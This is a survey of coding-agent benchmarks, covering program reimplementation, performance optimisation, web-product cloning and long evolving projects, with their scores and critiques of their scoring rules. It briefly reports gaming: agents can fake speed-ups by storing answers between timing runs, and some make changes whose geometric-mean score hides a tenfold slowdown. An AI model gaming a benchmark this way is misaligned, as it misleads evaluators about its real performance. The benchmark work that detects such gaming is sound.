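A task usually counts as solved only if the program passes every test, which is a severe standard when there are hundreds of them. If a program had a 99.9% chance of passing each of 770 tests, independently of the others, it would pass all of them 46% of the time (0.999⁷⁷⁰ ≈ 0.46). At 99.5% per test, it would do so 2% of the time. In practice, one mistake often breaks several related tests, so a program with the same average pass rate would pass all of them more often than this. Even so, an agent that scores zero may have written programs that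 mostly work.

### From zero to one solved task

Of the nine models that scored zero at the benchmark's release in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3.0% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 did so on 2.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1.6%, and the other six never did. The same tasks tended to be easy or hard for all the models, which scored higher on small tools such as the file finder fzf than on FFmpeg or PHP.

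About a week later, GPT-5.5 solved the first task at both its high and extra-high effort settings, once in C and once in Python (Lieret, 2026, *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh*). The program was cmatrix, which fills a terminal with falling characters, according to BestHub's *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude on the Zero‑Score Programming Benchmark*. GPT-5.5 tried more than forty combinations of the program's options before writing the C version. *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) lists GPT-5.5 in mid-May as having solved one task (0.5%) and passed at least 95% of the tests on 13.5% of tasks.

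In July 2026, *SpecFirst* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reported that the strongest models still scored below 1%. Claude Fable 5, released in June, has no usable score of its own. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports a 100% fallback rate on ProgramBench, meaning that its safeguards kept the model itself from doing the tasks.

Some of the failures may be due to flaws in the benchmark. A critique titled *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* gives the example of seqtk, a tool for analysing biological sequences. The hidden tests use two of its subcommands that are missing from the documentation given to the agent, so an agent could only guess their names. Yang and colleagues had audited all 200 tasks and found no test of an undocumented command, so their audit seems to have missed this case. One case is weak evidence about the other 199 tasks, but under an all-or-nothing rule a single undiscoverable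 command makes a task practically unsolvable.

Many other failures come from agents that explore too little or forget what they found. Chen and colleagues followed GPT-5.5 as it copied gomplate, a program that fills in text templates using a large library of built-in functions. The agent read the full index of function groups on its fourth turn, but over the next 25 turns it never returned to six of them and left them out of its copy, so 126 tests failed. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, correctly read how a function named `Seq` should work, then wrote it wrongly about fifty turns later. It reorganised that part of the program five times without checking the documentation again, and 25 of the 43 `Seq` tests failed.

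SpecFirst splits the job to prevent this. One agent explores the executable and writes down how it behaves, including its error messages and what happens when a user combines options. A second agent then builds the program using these notes. Across four models, test pass rates rose by 6.9% to 21.3%. The second agent can still query the original executable, so the two together may explore more than one agent would, which could explain part of the gain.

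### Switching languages, and the code that agents write

To see whether agents were reproducing memorized code, Yang and colleagues reran the benchmark and required the copy to use a different programming language from the original. Scores fell noticeably for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, rose by 4.2% for each of the three GPT models, and barely changed for the rest.

This experiment is weak evidence about memory, because agents had already chosen a different language in half of the ordinary runs, and a model that remembers a C program can still translate it into Python. Yang and colleagues suggest that scores rose because models may be poor judges of which language suits them, so the rule pushed some towards a better choice. Under the rule, Python's share of the runs rose from 36% to 51%.

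The tests don't check how agents organise their code. Yang and colleagues compared 207 copies that passed at least 75% of their tests with the originals. The copies had a median of 3 files, against 15 in the originals, and most put all or nearly all of their code in the top-level folder. For the four models examined, the copies had between 10% and 29% as many functions as the originals, and the functions were longer. The median copy was 1,173 lines long, compared with 3,068 for the median original. Some of that difference is probably due to missing features, since a copy could fail up to a quarter of its tests and still be included.

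GPT-5.4 typically wrote nearly all of its code in a single turn, and in 39.5% of its runs it never changed a file after creating it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked more like a programmer, averaging 18.3 changes to existing files per run. A one-file program may be quick to write and run perfectly well, but it can be harder to change later. People usually split large programs into parts so that they can change one without reading the rest. ProgramBench doesn't test this because its tasks never involve changing a finished program.

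### MirrorCode: fewer programs and much larger budgets

Epoch AI and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, released MirrorCode in June 2026. The agent must write a copy of an existing program in an assigned programming language. As in ProgramBench, it can run the original but can't read its code or go online. The 25 target programs include Unix utilities, interpreters, and tools for compression, cryptography and biology.

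Epoch AI also lets the agent see some of the tests. The agent can use a tool to run its unfinished program against them any number of times without ending the session. On average, 34% of the tests stay hidden. A task counts as solved only if the copy's output exactly matches the original's on every test, visible or hidden.

The budgets in Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* allow for very long runs. An attempt at one of its largest tasks ran for 19 days without human help and cost $2,600. According to *MirrorCode*, many other software benchmarks spend about $1 to $10 on a task, even when the work would take a person weeks.

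The best-known result is for gotree, a program of about 16,000 lines and more than 40 commands that biologists use to edit evolutionary trees. Claude Opus 4.7 reimplemented it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that a programmer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, based on judgement rather than a timed trial. The best copies passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, failing one on a rarely used command for date labels. They therefore did not solve the task under the benchmark's rule, though Epoch AI reasonably treats them as near-perfect.

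Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 466* that, across all models and attempts, 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect copy, and four more had a copy that passed over 99% of the tests. The hardest was ruff, which checks and formats Python code. Clark also quotes the developers as saying that Opus 4.7 reimplemented pkl, an Apple configuration language with 61,000 lines of code. But The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that every model failed on every program in the largest size group. Both accounts can be true if the copy of pkl was nearly perfect, like the copy of gotree.

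At the June launch, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 56% of tasks solved, followed by GPT-5.5 with 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 32%. The developers estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. Epoch AI's running leaderboard uses only the 15 medium and large programs, each in two languages (generally Go, which is common, and Ada, which is rare). Models get three attempts per task, each limited to 10 billion tokens and seven days. The leaderboard's scores are not directly comparable with those in the MirrorCode paper, which covered all 25 programs and mostly allowed 1 billion tokens.

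Epoch AI screened the programs for signs that models had memorised the original code in training. Agents reimplemented several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did, which is good evidence that recall alone does not explain the scores. It is still unclear how much models gain from knowing roughly how a program works, since the screen might not detect such knowledge. Epoch AI says it cannot rule out some effect.

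### Why one model scores 0% and 56%

Claude Opus 4.7 solved none of ProgramBench's tasks in May and 56% of MirrorCode's in June. The two benchmarks involve the same kind of work, but their conditions differ in several ways.

| | ProgramBench | MirrorCode |
|---|---|---|
| Number of programs | 200 | 25 |
| Size of the originals | 212 to 2.7 million lines, median 8,635 | Examples include gotree (16,000 lines) and pkl (61,000) |
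| Limits per attempt | 6 hours and 1,000 steps | Mostly 1 billion tokens in the paper; 10 billion tokens and 7 days on the leaderboard |
| Example cost, Claude Opus 4.7 | $3.81 per task on average | $251 for gotree |
| Tests the agent can run | None | About two thirds |
| Language of the copy | The agent's choice | Assigned |
| Rule for solving a task | Pass every test | Pass every test |

Program size alone can't explain the gap. Gotree is nearly twice as long as the median ProgramBench original, which has 8,635 lines, while at first no model solved even the shortest ProgramBench task. The pass rule can't explain the gap either, because it is equally strict in both benchmarks, but it does affect how their headline results compare. A copy like the best one of gotree would count as a failure on ProgramBench and appear only in the share of tasks with at least 95% of tests passed.

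Opus 4.7 spent about 66 times as much on gotree as on an average ProgramBench task, but ProgramBench's limits rarely stopped agents. In 98.1% of runs, the agent submitted its work voluntarily, and GPT-5.4 did so after a median of 17 commands. More time would probably have changed little for agents that left most of their time unused. In the MirrorCode experiments, by contrast, some agents kept going until the budget ran out. Axis of Ordinary (2026), in *Links for 2026-04-12*, quotes the developers' April preview, which reports that on harder tasks the models were still making progress when they hit their token limits.

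The visible tests are a likely reason for the difference in stopping. When a MirrorCode agent's program fails 40 visible tests, the agent can see that it has not finished and where to look for the problems. A ProgramBench agent can get the same information only by choosing the right inputs and comparing the two programs itself. The gomplate failures are consistent with an agent skipping features and having no failing tests to reveal them.

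The choice of programs may matter too. MirrorCode's developers picked a small set and are confident that each task gives the agent enough information. ProgramBench has a larger set, collected semi-automatically, and at least one of its tasks includes undocumented commands.

ProgramBench's zero is not evidence that Opus 4.7 was unable to write a program of several thousand lines, nor are MirrorCode's results evidence that it could have done so reliably without ready-made tests. Which condition matters most is unknown, and finding out would require running the same programs with and without visible tests, at the same budget. The two benchmarks also rank the leading models differently. Lieret found GPT-5.5 well ahead of Opus 4.7 on every ProgramBench measure, but Opus 4.7 led by 12 points on MirrorCode. Exploring an unfamiliar program may therefore take different skills from working through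 a long list of failures.

### Building from written requirements

*NL2Repo-Bench* gives the agent an empty workspace and a single requirements document for a Python library. The agent must write an installable library, and the grader runs the original library's tests on it. The version presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 reports that the best agents passed about 40% of the tests on average and rarely completed a library. Some agents stopped early, while others lost track of the overall design or wrote interdependent files that no longer fitted together after a change.

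Tests taken from a real library call its functions by name, so creation tasks have the same naming problem as extension tasks, on a larger scale. The requirements therefore have to tell the agent which parts the library should have. Yang and colleagues object that this leaves little of the design to the agent, which is partly why they built ProgramBench's tests around executables.

Another solution is to specify only the program's inputs and outputs. *ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 problems selected from about 2,800 on a website that automatically grades university programming assignments. Each requires a project with several files, such as an interpreter or a management system. The website compiles each submission, runs it on hidden inputs and reports whether it gave a wrong answer, crashed, or used too much time or memory. An agent may submit 2 to 18 times, depending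 on the problem, so it gets some feedback without seeing the tests.

Tests of output can't tell whether the agent broke a rule about how to write the program, for example by using a forbidden library. Scripts and a language model therefore review the code, and the two results combine as follows:

*final score = 0.8 × execution score + 0.2 × review score*

OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 had the best result, a partial score of 77.85, with 76.73 for execution and 82.31 for review. The acceptance rate across agents was only 27.38%. Wrong answers made up 42% of failures, and programs that ran too slowly another 14%. Agents averaged 138 turns per problem, and longer runs tended to score lower, perhaps because hard problems cause both.

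Some ProjDevBench problems come with part of the code and others start from nothing. Codex with GPT-5 had an execution score of 79.24 on the first group and 69.22 on the second. Codex with Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 66.07 to 31.88, while Cursor with Gemini 3 Pro fell only from 72.87 to 71.47. These differences are limited evidence about the effect of starting from nothing, because the two groups contain different problems. The overall averages fit a split of 15 problems with code and 5 without, so one unusually hard assignment could account for much of a drop.

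### Cloning commercial web products

*SWE-Marathon-Ext* (Chauhan, Varia and colleagues, 2026) adds 12 tasks to SWE-Marathon, a set of 20 long software tasks. In each new task, the agent builds a working version of a well-known web product, such as the appointment scheduler Calendly, the online-shop builder Shopify or the note-taking app Notion. The agent gets a detailed specification of how other programs will communicate with the product, and designs the rest itself.

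Two sets of tests grade each build. The first sends requests directly to the server, with 39 to 187 checks per product. In the second, another AI agent opens the product in a browser and tries to complete ordinary tasks by clicking and typing. Experts built a reference version of each product, which had to score 100% on both sets in three separate gradings. The table gives the average percentage of checks passed in August 2026, over three attempts at each product.

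| Model | Server tests | Browser tests | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71 | 78 | 74 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 67 | 73 |
| Grok 4.5 | 70 | 65 | 67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71 | 59 | 65 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 43 | 41 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 29 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39 | 17 | 28 |
| GLM-5.2 | 33 | 20 | 27 |

Server checks or browser checks alone would have missed serious faults. GPT-5.5's version of HubSpot, a program for managing customers, passed about 85% of the server checks but only 14% of the browser checks, because users could not reach many of the features. In parts of what GPT-5.6 Sol built, an action appeared to succeed on screen but the server stored the wrong data or none.

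Chauhan and colleagues trace most of the lost points to three kinds of mistake. Many builds failed when two requests arrived at once. In 22 of the 24 Shopify builds, two customers could buy the last item in stock, and in 16 of the 24 Calendly builds, two people could book the same appointment. Agents also made mistakes in handling time, and 18 Calendly builds offered appointments during the hour that clocks skip in spring. Finally, agents often failed to make the product reject invalid requests. 23 of the 24 Notion builds accepted a badly formed date or an invalid choice from a list.

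The researchers conclude that agents build standard features, such as logging in, much more reliably than each product's difficult core feature. In Shopify, for instance, agents passed 72% of the basic tests but 8% of those for simultaneous checkouts. This comparison exaggerates the contrast because it uses only the best-scoring and worst-scoring groups of tests for each product. Averaged across products, agents passed 79% of login tests, 50% of tests with simultaneous requests and 43% of tests involving time. Creating, viewing, editing and deleting records are among the most standard web features, but agents passed only 53% of the tests for them.

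## Computation tasks: correct algorithms and faster code

In a computation task, the agent writes or improves a program that performs a calculation, without screens or user accounts. The grader can compare the program's answer with one known to be right. The compute tasks in Scratch check only whether the answer is correct, but other benchmarks also measure speed, memory use or the quality of an approximate answer.

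### A graph library that must run 5,000 times faster

One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 is to write a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for working with graphs. A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the nodes of one can turn it into the other. NetworkX's *Isomorphism* page lists three functions based on the VF2++ algorithm. The first checks whether two graphs are isomorphic, the second finds one way to match up their nodes, and the third lists every way.

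Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) quotes the task's instruction, which describes two gates that the new library must pass. The correctness gate compares the library's results with those of NetworkX 3.4.2. The test graphs include awkward cases such as empty graphs, nodes joined to themselves, and node names that mix numbers with other kinds of data. The library must treat the number 1 and the value `True` as equal because Python does.

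The speed gate times the yes-or-no function on pairs of random graphs with 300 nodes, each joined to exactly five others. Because every node has the same number of neighbours, counting neighbours doesn't help match the nodes of one graph to those of the other. The new library must be at least 5,000 times faster than NetworkX on average. If NetworkX took ten seconds on a pair, the new library would have two milliseconds. Translating NetworkX's method from Python into a faster language would probably not be enough, so the agent also needs a better search algorithm.

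The fixed threshold reduces a continuous measurement of speed to a pass or a fail. A library that is 4,900 times faster fails, and one that is 50,000 times faster gets no more credit than one that barely passes.

### How to average speed-ups

A speed-up is the old running time divided by the new one. The speed gate combines the speed-ups *s_1* to *s_n* on its *n* pairs of graphs using the geometric mean:

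*geometric mean = (s_1 × s_2 × … × s_n)^(1/n)*

Suppose there are three pairs, with speed-ups of 1,000, 5,000 and 25,000. Their product is 125 billion, and the cube root of that is 5,000, so the library just passes. The first speed-up is a fifth of the target and the third is five times the target, so the two cancel out.

The ordinary average of the same numbers is 10,333, because the largest one makes up most of the total. Speed-ups of 100, 100 and 15,000 have a geometric mean of about 531 but an ordinary average of 5,067, which would pass even though the library is far too slow on two of the three pairs.

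A very large speed-up can still hide a slowdown. Shetty, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *GSO*, a benchmark of software optimisation, give the example of speed-ups of 0.1 and 1,000. The geometric mean is 10, yet the program now takes ten times as long on the first test. They found agents making changes of this kind, so they use the harmonic mean instead:

*harmonic mean = n / (1/s_1 + 1/s_2 + … + 1/s_n)*

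This gives 0.2 for the same two numbers. If each test originally took one second, the total time has risen from 2 seconds to about 10, so 0.2 is the true overall speed-up. The problem is probably smaller in the graph task, where all the timed graphs are the same kind.

### Beating the code behind published papers

The graph task's target is a number someone chose, whereas Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) set the targets in *FrontierCS 2* by measuring researchers' own code. For 47 of the 48 tasks, they took the software released with a computer-science paper, deleted the part that implements the paper's main contribution, and asked the agent to write something better. The other task is an original code-breaking challenge. The tasks cover 13 fields, including databases, cryptography and robotics.

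The agent has five hours and no internet access. It can submit a version at any time and receive a score on a set of development workloads, but it never sees the authors' code or the final tests. At the end, it chooses one version for grading.

To pass, that version must meet a threshold set relative to the authors' code on every metric and every final workload. In one video-generation task, the agent's program may take at most 96% of the time the authors' code takes, and its image quality must stay within a narrow band of theirs. An agent that reproduced the authors' code perfectly from memory would fail that task, because it would only match their speed.

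Claude Opus 5.5 passed 28 of the 48 tasks (58%). The other 11 agents each passed fewer than half, and all 12 failed the same 16 tasks. Each agent attempted each task only once, so small gaps between agents mean little. The pass rule is strict. On the video task, GPT-6 Astra's program was faster than the authors' program on every clip and more accurate on average, but it failed because two clips missed the quality limits.

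In a cryptography task on QuarterPIR, an agent found a better method than the original. QuarterPIR lets someone look up a database entry without the server learning which one. After each lookup, the user's computer has to update some stored information, which requires one value from the server. Requesting only that value would reveal where the previous lookup went. In the original method, the server therefore sends a value for every group of entries in the database, and the user's computer ignores the ones it doesn't need.

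Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced this long list with two checksums, numbers calculated from all the values together. The user's computer already has its own copy of the values and knows the only two places where its copy might be wrong. A simplified example with ordinary addition shows why two checksums are enough. Suppose the third and seventh values are in doubt. The server sends the sum of all the values, and a second sum in which it first multiplies each value by its position. After subtracting the values it knows, the user's computer is left with two equations:

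*x_3 + x_7 = 12*

*3x_3 + 7x_7 = 56*

The only solution is *x_3* = 7 and *x_7* = 5. The server sends the same two sums whichever value the user needs, so the request reveals nothing about which one that is. Some disk-storage systems use the same construction to recover the contents of two failed disks.

Most agents passed this task, but no other passing program reduced the data per lookup by nearly as much. The discovery did not stand out in the scores, since GPT-6.1 Sol scored slightly higher with a far smaller reduction. Mang and colleagues noticed the new method only when they read the code.

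### Speeding up real repositories

Three benchmarks from 2025 take their targets from speedups that programmers made to existing projects. *GSO* (Shetty and colleagues) has 102 tasks, *SWE-Perf* (He, Liu and colleagues) has 140, and *SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues) has 498. In each task, the agent gets the project as it was before the improvement and must make it faster without breaking it.

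| | GSO | SWE-Perf | SWE-fficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the grader times | Performance tests generated by a model | The project's existing unit tests | A script written by hand to show the slow operation |
| How it scores | Share of tasks with at least 95% of the expert's speed-up | Average reduction in running time | Harmonic mean of the agent's speed-up divided by the expert's |
| Best result | 44.1%, Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.26%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (experts: 10.85%) | 0.225, Claude Opus 4.5 |
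| Date of result | July 2026 | 2025 | April 2026 |

Scores on GSO have risen quickly. No model reached 5% when the benchmark came out in May 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 became the first to reach 25% that winter, according to GSO (2025). In the results collected in Stanford AIMS Lab's *GSO*, GPT-5.5 scored 40.2% and solved four fewer tasks than Claude Opus 4.7.

Agents often speed up the wrong part of a program. In SWE-fficiency, more than 68% of the experts' gains came from functions that the agent never edited. Agents also tended to stop after their first success, well before they ran out of steps. In one task from pandas, a library for handling tables of data, the expert removed a slow conversion and made the operation 20.5 times faster. Claude 3.7 Sonnet added a shortcut for columns with no missing values, which made the operation 2.3 times faster, and it scored about 0.11 (2.3 divided by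 20.5).

An agent can also fake a speed-up by storing the answer from one timing run and returning it in the next. Ma and colleagues' harness rejects such programs, and the GSO leaderboard has a second set of scores that penalises them.

### A few bad tasks can decide the score

On SWE-fficiency, Claude Opus 4.5 beat the expert on 43% of the tasks and made the program faster on another 47%. Its score of 0.225, which suggests less than a quarter of the expert's speed-up, is this low because the benchmark takes a harmonic mean across 498 separate tasks, so a handful of failures outweigh everything else. The harmonic mean works well inside a GSO task, where a slowdown on one test should count heavily.

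Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, calculated how much each task contributed to each agent's final score. On one task, Claude Opus 4.5 achieved only 0.00134 of the expert's speed-up, and that task accounted for a third of the weight in its final score. Matching the expert on that task alone would have raised the score from 0.225 to about 0.34. For the eight agents they examined, the worst ten tasks accounted for between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight.

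Chen and colleagues then recalculated the scores, limiting how much one task could count against an agent. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.155 to 0.952, moving it from third place to first. Its median result almost exactly matched the expert's. The official score may suit someone who can't risk a severe slowdown, but it is a poor guide to how agents do on a typical task.

### Telling a speed-up from noise

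A correct program passes the same test every time, but its running time varies. Other programs compete for the processor, and data may or may not already be in its fast memory. Benchmark builders therefore time each program repeatedly. To do this, He and colleagues run a few tests first to warm up the computer, time each test 20 times, discard extreme values and check that the difference in the remaining times is statistically significant. Ma and colleagues reserve processor cores for each program. They keep a task only if the expert's improvement is more than twice the standard deviation, a measure of how much the times vary. If the standard deviation is 0.2 seconds, the improvement must be more than 0.4 seconds, so a cut from 10 seconds to 9.7 doesn't count.

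Repeating a test on one computer can't reveal every error. *How to benchmark* (2026) describes two programs that should have been equally fast but differed by perhaps 10%. The difference came from the position of their instructions in memory, which stayed the same from run to run. The researchers confirmed this by making 16 copies of the program with irrelevant data added to shift the instructions.

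Chen and colleagues tested whether the experts' improvements could be reproduced on other computers. They ran all 740 reference solutions three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine, for 12 runs per task.

| | GSO | SWE-Perf | SWE-fficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 102 | 140 | 498 |
| Expert's version faster in all 12 runs | 91 | 48 | 470 |
| Task met the benchmark's own entry rule in all 12 runs | 39 | 11 | 411 |
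| Median change in running time | −54.20% | −0.03% | −56.04% |
| Median variation between runs, in percentage points | 3.81 | 1.41 | 2.41 |

SWE-Perf had the least variation between runs but lost the most tasks, because most of its improvements are too small to detect reliably. Its unit tests check correctness, and many barely run the code that the expert made faster. An agent's score of 2.26% is hard to interpret when the expert's own gain disappears on another machine. GSO also lost many tasks, even though most of its reference solutions were still faster, because its entry rule generally requires a speed-up of at least 1.2 times on every selected test.

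*SWE-Opt* (Sarıkayak, Ghonim and colleagues, 2026) repeats each measurement in several fresh containers until the average is precise enough. It also measures memory use, since a program can often save time by storing more data. The experts' changes reduced peak memory in 70.6% of the 102 tasks, while the models achieved almost no reductions. Letting three of the models work as agents made more of their changes correct but did not make the programs faster.

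### Requirements, design and maintenance

Cognition uses the graph task as an example of how little some benchmarks leave an agent to infer. The instruction states which functions to replace, which features to leave out, which version to match and how fast the result must be. The agent still has to find a good algorithm, but it doesn't have to work out what the user wants. A colleague might say only that "matching graphs is too slow", and the programmer would then have to ask which graphs matter and how fast the code needs to be.

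In GSO and SWE-fficiency, the agent must also find the slow code itself, but the benchmarks still supply an example of the slow operation. Chen and colleagues point out that engineers usually start earlier, by studying measurements of a whole system to decide which part is worth speeding up.

A speed test is also a poor measure of whether other programmers could maintain the result. In another pandas task, GPT-5 mini made an operation 1.98 times faster, versus 1.38 times for the expert, so it scored above 1. But Ma and colleagues use its edit as an example of code that is hard to maintain, because the edit adds a special fast route that depends on details of the object the code receives. The expert had replaced one step with a simpler built-in one.

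A faster design can be worse in ways the grader doesn't measure. In a FrontierCS 2 task, agents redesigned a circuit that selects which data packet a network device sends next. Claude Opus 5.5's design was the fastest and got the highest score. On the largest test, however, it needed more circuitry than any other passing design, and it can't handle queues as large as the original was built for.

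## Long projects with changing or scattered requirements

A benchmark that ends after one change can't penalise an agent for writing code that is hard to change again. All three agents in the euro example got the right total. If the library asks for pounds a month later, the agent that added a `currency` setting needs only one more exchange rate. The agent that wrote `fee_report_in_euros` will probably copy that function, along with any rounding mistakes in it.

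Later requests can also replace earlier ones. If the library raises its fee limit from $5.00 to $6.00, the expected fee in the test for a book 40 days late must change from 500 cents to 600, but the other old tests still apply. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026), which sends an agent a series of requests about one project, argues that graders should keep testing every requirement still in force, because tests of only the latest request miss damage to earlier features.

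### StaminaBench: change after change to a web service

*StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, June 2026) has an agent build a small web service that stores records, such as users and orders, and answers requests about them. The first version has two or three types of record. The agent then receives five changes at a time, such as adding a field, renaming a record type or deleting one.

The benchmark can generate any number of these rounds because it keeps its own exact description of what the service should do. Each round, or turn, has four steps:

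1. Choose five changes that are valid for the current description, either at random or with a language model.
2. Apply them to the description.
3. Explain the changes to the agent in words.
4. Generate tests from the updated description and run them by sending requests to the agent's service.

An ordinary program generates the tests, so they always match the description. Tests from a real project's history would be harder to use, because after a few turns the agent's code differs from the project's in many small ways, even if both are correct.

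A run ends at the first turn the agent can't get right, and the score is the average number of turns passed, including the first version. Sobal and colleagues tested seven open models on 20 sequences of 100 turns. The table gives the averages for two of the strongest models in the OpenCode harness.

| What happens when tests fail | GLM-5 | Qwen3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| The run ends | 4.5 | 1.1 |
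| Two retries, told only that tests failed | 10.7 | 2.8 |
| Two retries, told which checks failed and how | 57.0 | 39.4 |

Without feedback, the best average in any harness was 6.2 turns, by GLM-5 in mini-SWE-agent. Most of the gain in the table came from the details in the feedback, since retries without those details helped far less. The harness also mattered, as GLM-5 averaged only 15.1 turns in mini-SWE-agent even with detailed feedback.

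A short run doesn't require a high error rate. If an agent passes each turn with probability *p*, independently of the others, the average number of turns before its first failure is

*p + p² + p³ + … = p / (1 − p)*

An average of 4.5 turns corresponds to *p* = 82% per turn, or about 96% for each of the five changes in a turn. An average of 57 turns, allowing for the end of the sequence, corresponds to nearly 99% per turn. Raising *p* from 82% to nearly 99% therefore makes the average run almost 13 times as long.

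The formula assumes that the fifteenth turn is no harder than the second. Sobal and colleagues suspect that agents pay less attention to the instructions as the conversation grows. In many failures, the agent broke a rule it already had, such as one against accepting an empty value in a required field, even though the instructions stayed in a file it could reread. But the averages can't show whether errors become more likely over time, because each run stops at its first uncorrected failure. *EvoWeb* (2026) notes that Web-Bench and EvoCode-Bench also end a run after a failed check.

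The feedback came from a complete set of tests, which few people have when they ask an agent for a change. The results also leave out leading commercial models. Sobal and colleagues estimated that one set of 20 sequences would have cost about $22,700 with GPT-5.5.

### Whole version upgrades: SWE-EVO and RoadmapBench

*SWE-EVO* (2025) combines many changes into one long task by asking an agent to carry a Python project from one release to the next, which may involve the work of several pull requests. Each task has an average of 793 tests that passed before the changes and must still pass afterward. GPT-5 in OpenHands solved 21% of the tasks, compared with 65% on SWE-bench Verified, according to the survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026). The benchmark has only 48 tasks, so 21% is about ten.

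Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *RoadmapBench* that SWE-EVO takes its instructions directly from release notes without checking that they cover what the tests require. Some failures on SWE-EVO may therefore be due to missing information. Their own benchmark, released in May 2026, has 115 upgrades from 17 projects in five languages. The median upgrade changes about 3,700 lines in 51 files, compared with an average of 611 lines in SWE-EVO. Each instruction divides the upgrade into 3 to 12 targets and gives the function names, default values and error behaviour that the tests rely on.

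Every target has its own tests and a weight. Xu and colleagues report the share of upgrades in which the agent met every target. They also report a completion score, which is the average weighted share of targets met. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, meeting every target in 39.1% of the upgrades, with a completion score of 69.2%. GPT-5.4 met every target in 29.6% and had a completion score of 49.7%.

Claude's failures must have been concentrated in some of the upgrades. If it had met each target with a probability of 69.2%, independently of the rest, it would have finished an upgrade with five targets only 16% of the time (0.692⁵ ≈ 0.16), and it did much better than that. Upgrades with more targets were still harder, and Claude finished only 15% of those with seven or more.

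On average, models met 64% of the targets that were bug fixes but 36% of those that required a new component. Xu and colleagues had a language model classify the failures, and it classified 58% of Claude Opus 4.6's failures as programs that built successfully but behaved incorrectly.

Both benchmarks test agents on large jobs, but the agent gets all the requirements at the start and works on code that people wrote. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) argue in *SlopCodeBench* that an agent tested this way never has to deal with the consequences of its own early design decisions.

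### SlopCodeBench: extending the agent's own program

SlopCodeBench has 36 problems, divided into 196 stages called checkpoints. The agent writes the first version from scratch. At each later checkpoint, it gets a new specification and its files from the previous checkpoint, but not the earlier conversation. The specifications describe only what the program should do, and the agent never sees the tests.

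In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching source code. The first version searches Python files. The second adds JavaScript and C++, the third searches by the structure of the code instead of its text, the fourth adds automatic corrections, and the fifth adds three more languages. An agent that designs its first version around Python will have to rewrite much of its code for the second and fifth versions.

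No model completed any problem. GPT-5.5 had the best results, and they depend on which tests count:

- It passed every test, including those from earlier checkpoints, at 29 of the 196 checkpoints (14.8%).
- It passed every test of the new work at 55 checkpoints (28.1%).
- It passed the tests of the main new features at 131 checkpoints (66.8%).

At 26 checkpoints, all the new work was correct but something from an earlier checkpoint was not. These earlier errors nearly halved the number of fully correct checkpoints. At the other 141, part of the new work failed, and these results can't show how often older code caused the failure.

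Across models, the share of checkpoints that passed the tests of the main features fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end, while the average cost per checkpoint more than doubled. Later checkpoints may require harder features, so the fall may not be entirely due to the code becoming harder to extend.

Orlanski and colleagues therefore measure the code directly. Their first measure, erosion, uses cyclomatic complexity, which counts the separate routes through a function and rises with every decision such as "if the book is late". They give each function *f* a mass:

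*mass(f) = complexity(f) × √(lines of code in f)*

Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 16 and 100 lines, and four with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 160 (16 × √100) and the small ones have 20 each (4 × √25), so erosion is 160/240, or 0.67. The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code.

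| | Agents' programs | 473 open-source Python projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Share in which erosion rose over time | 77% | 53% |

In one problem, the main function in Claude Opus 4.7's code grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. It handled seven command options with seven nearly identical pieces of code instead of one shared function.

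Orlanski and colleagues also calculate that erosion grows five times as fast in agents' programs. This comparison is less reliable because a checkpoint adds a set of features, while an edit sampled from a project's history may change very little.

Cleaner code did not lead to more correct programs. When the instructions told GPT-5.5 to avoid wordy and over-complicated code, its erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Such instructions mostly improved the first version, and the code usually still got worse after that. The problems have at most eight checkpoints, so tidier code might help only in longer projects. *Multi-step SWE* (November 2026) also has agents build on their own code, but it gives them several hours per step, and its reference solutions reach tens of thousands of lines.

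### SWE-CoWork: requirements spread among 26 colleagues

All of these benchmarks give the agent each requirement in writing, but programmers at a company often have to find out what to build by asking. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) describes 101 assignments, each in a different real project, in which the agent works at a simulated company with 26 colleagues. Each colleague has particular responsibilities and knows only part of what the agent needs.

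The agent starts with a note of about 200 words, according to *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German report on the benchmark. It can read a project board, documents, old chats and past code changes, some of which contradict each other. The requirements are spread among six colleagues on average. The agent has eight hours to question these colleagues, write and test the code, and leave a handover note. The reference solutions add nearly 3,000 lines on average.

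Eleven models took part in November 2026. The table shows the three best.

| Model | Fail-to-pass tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
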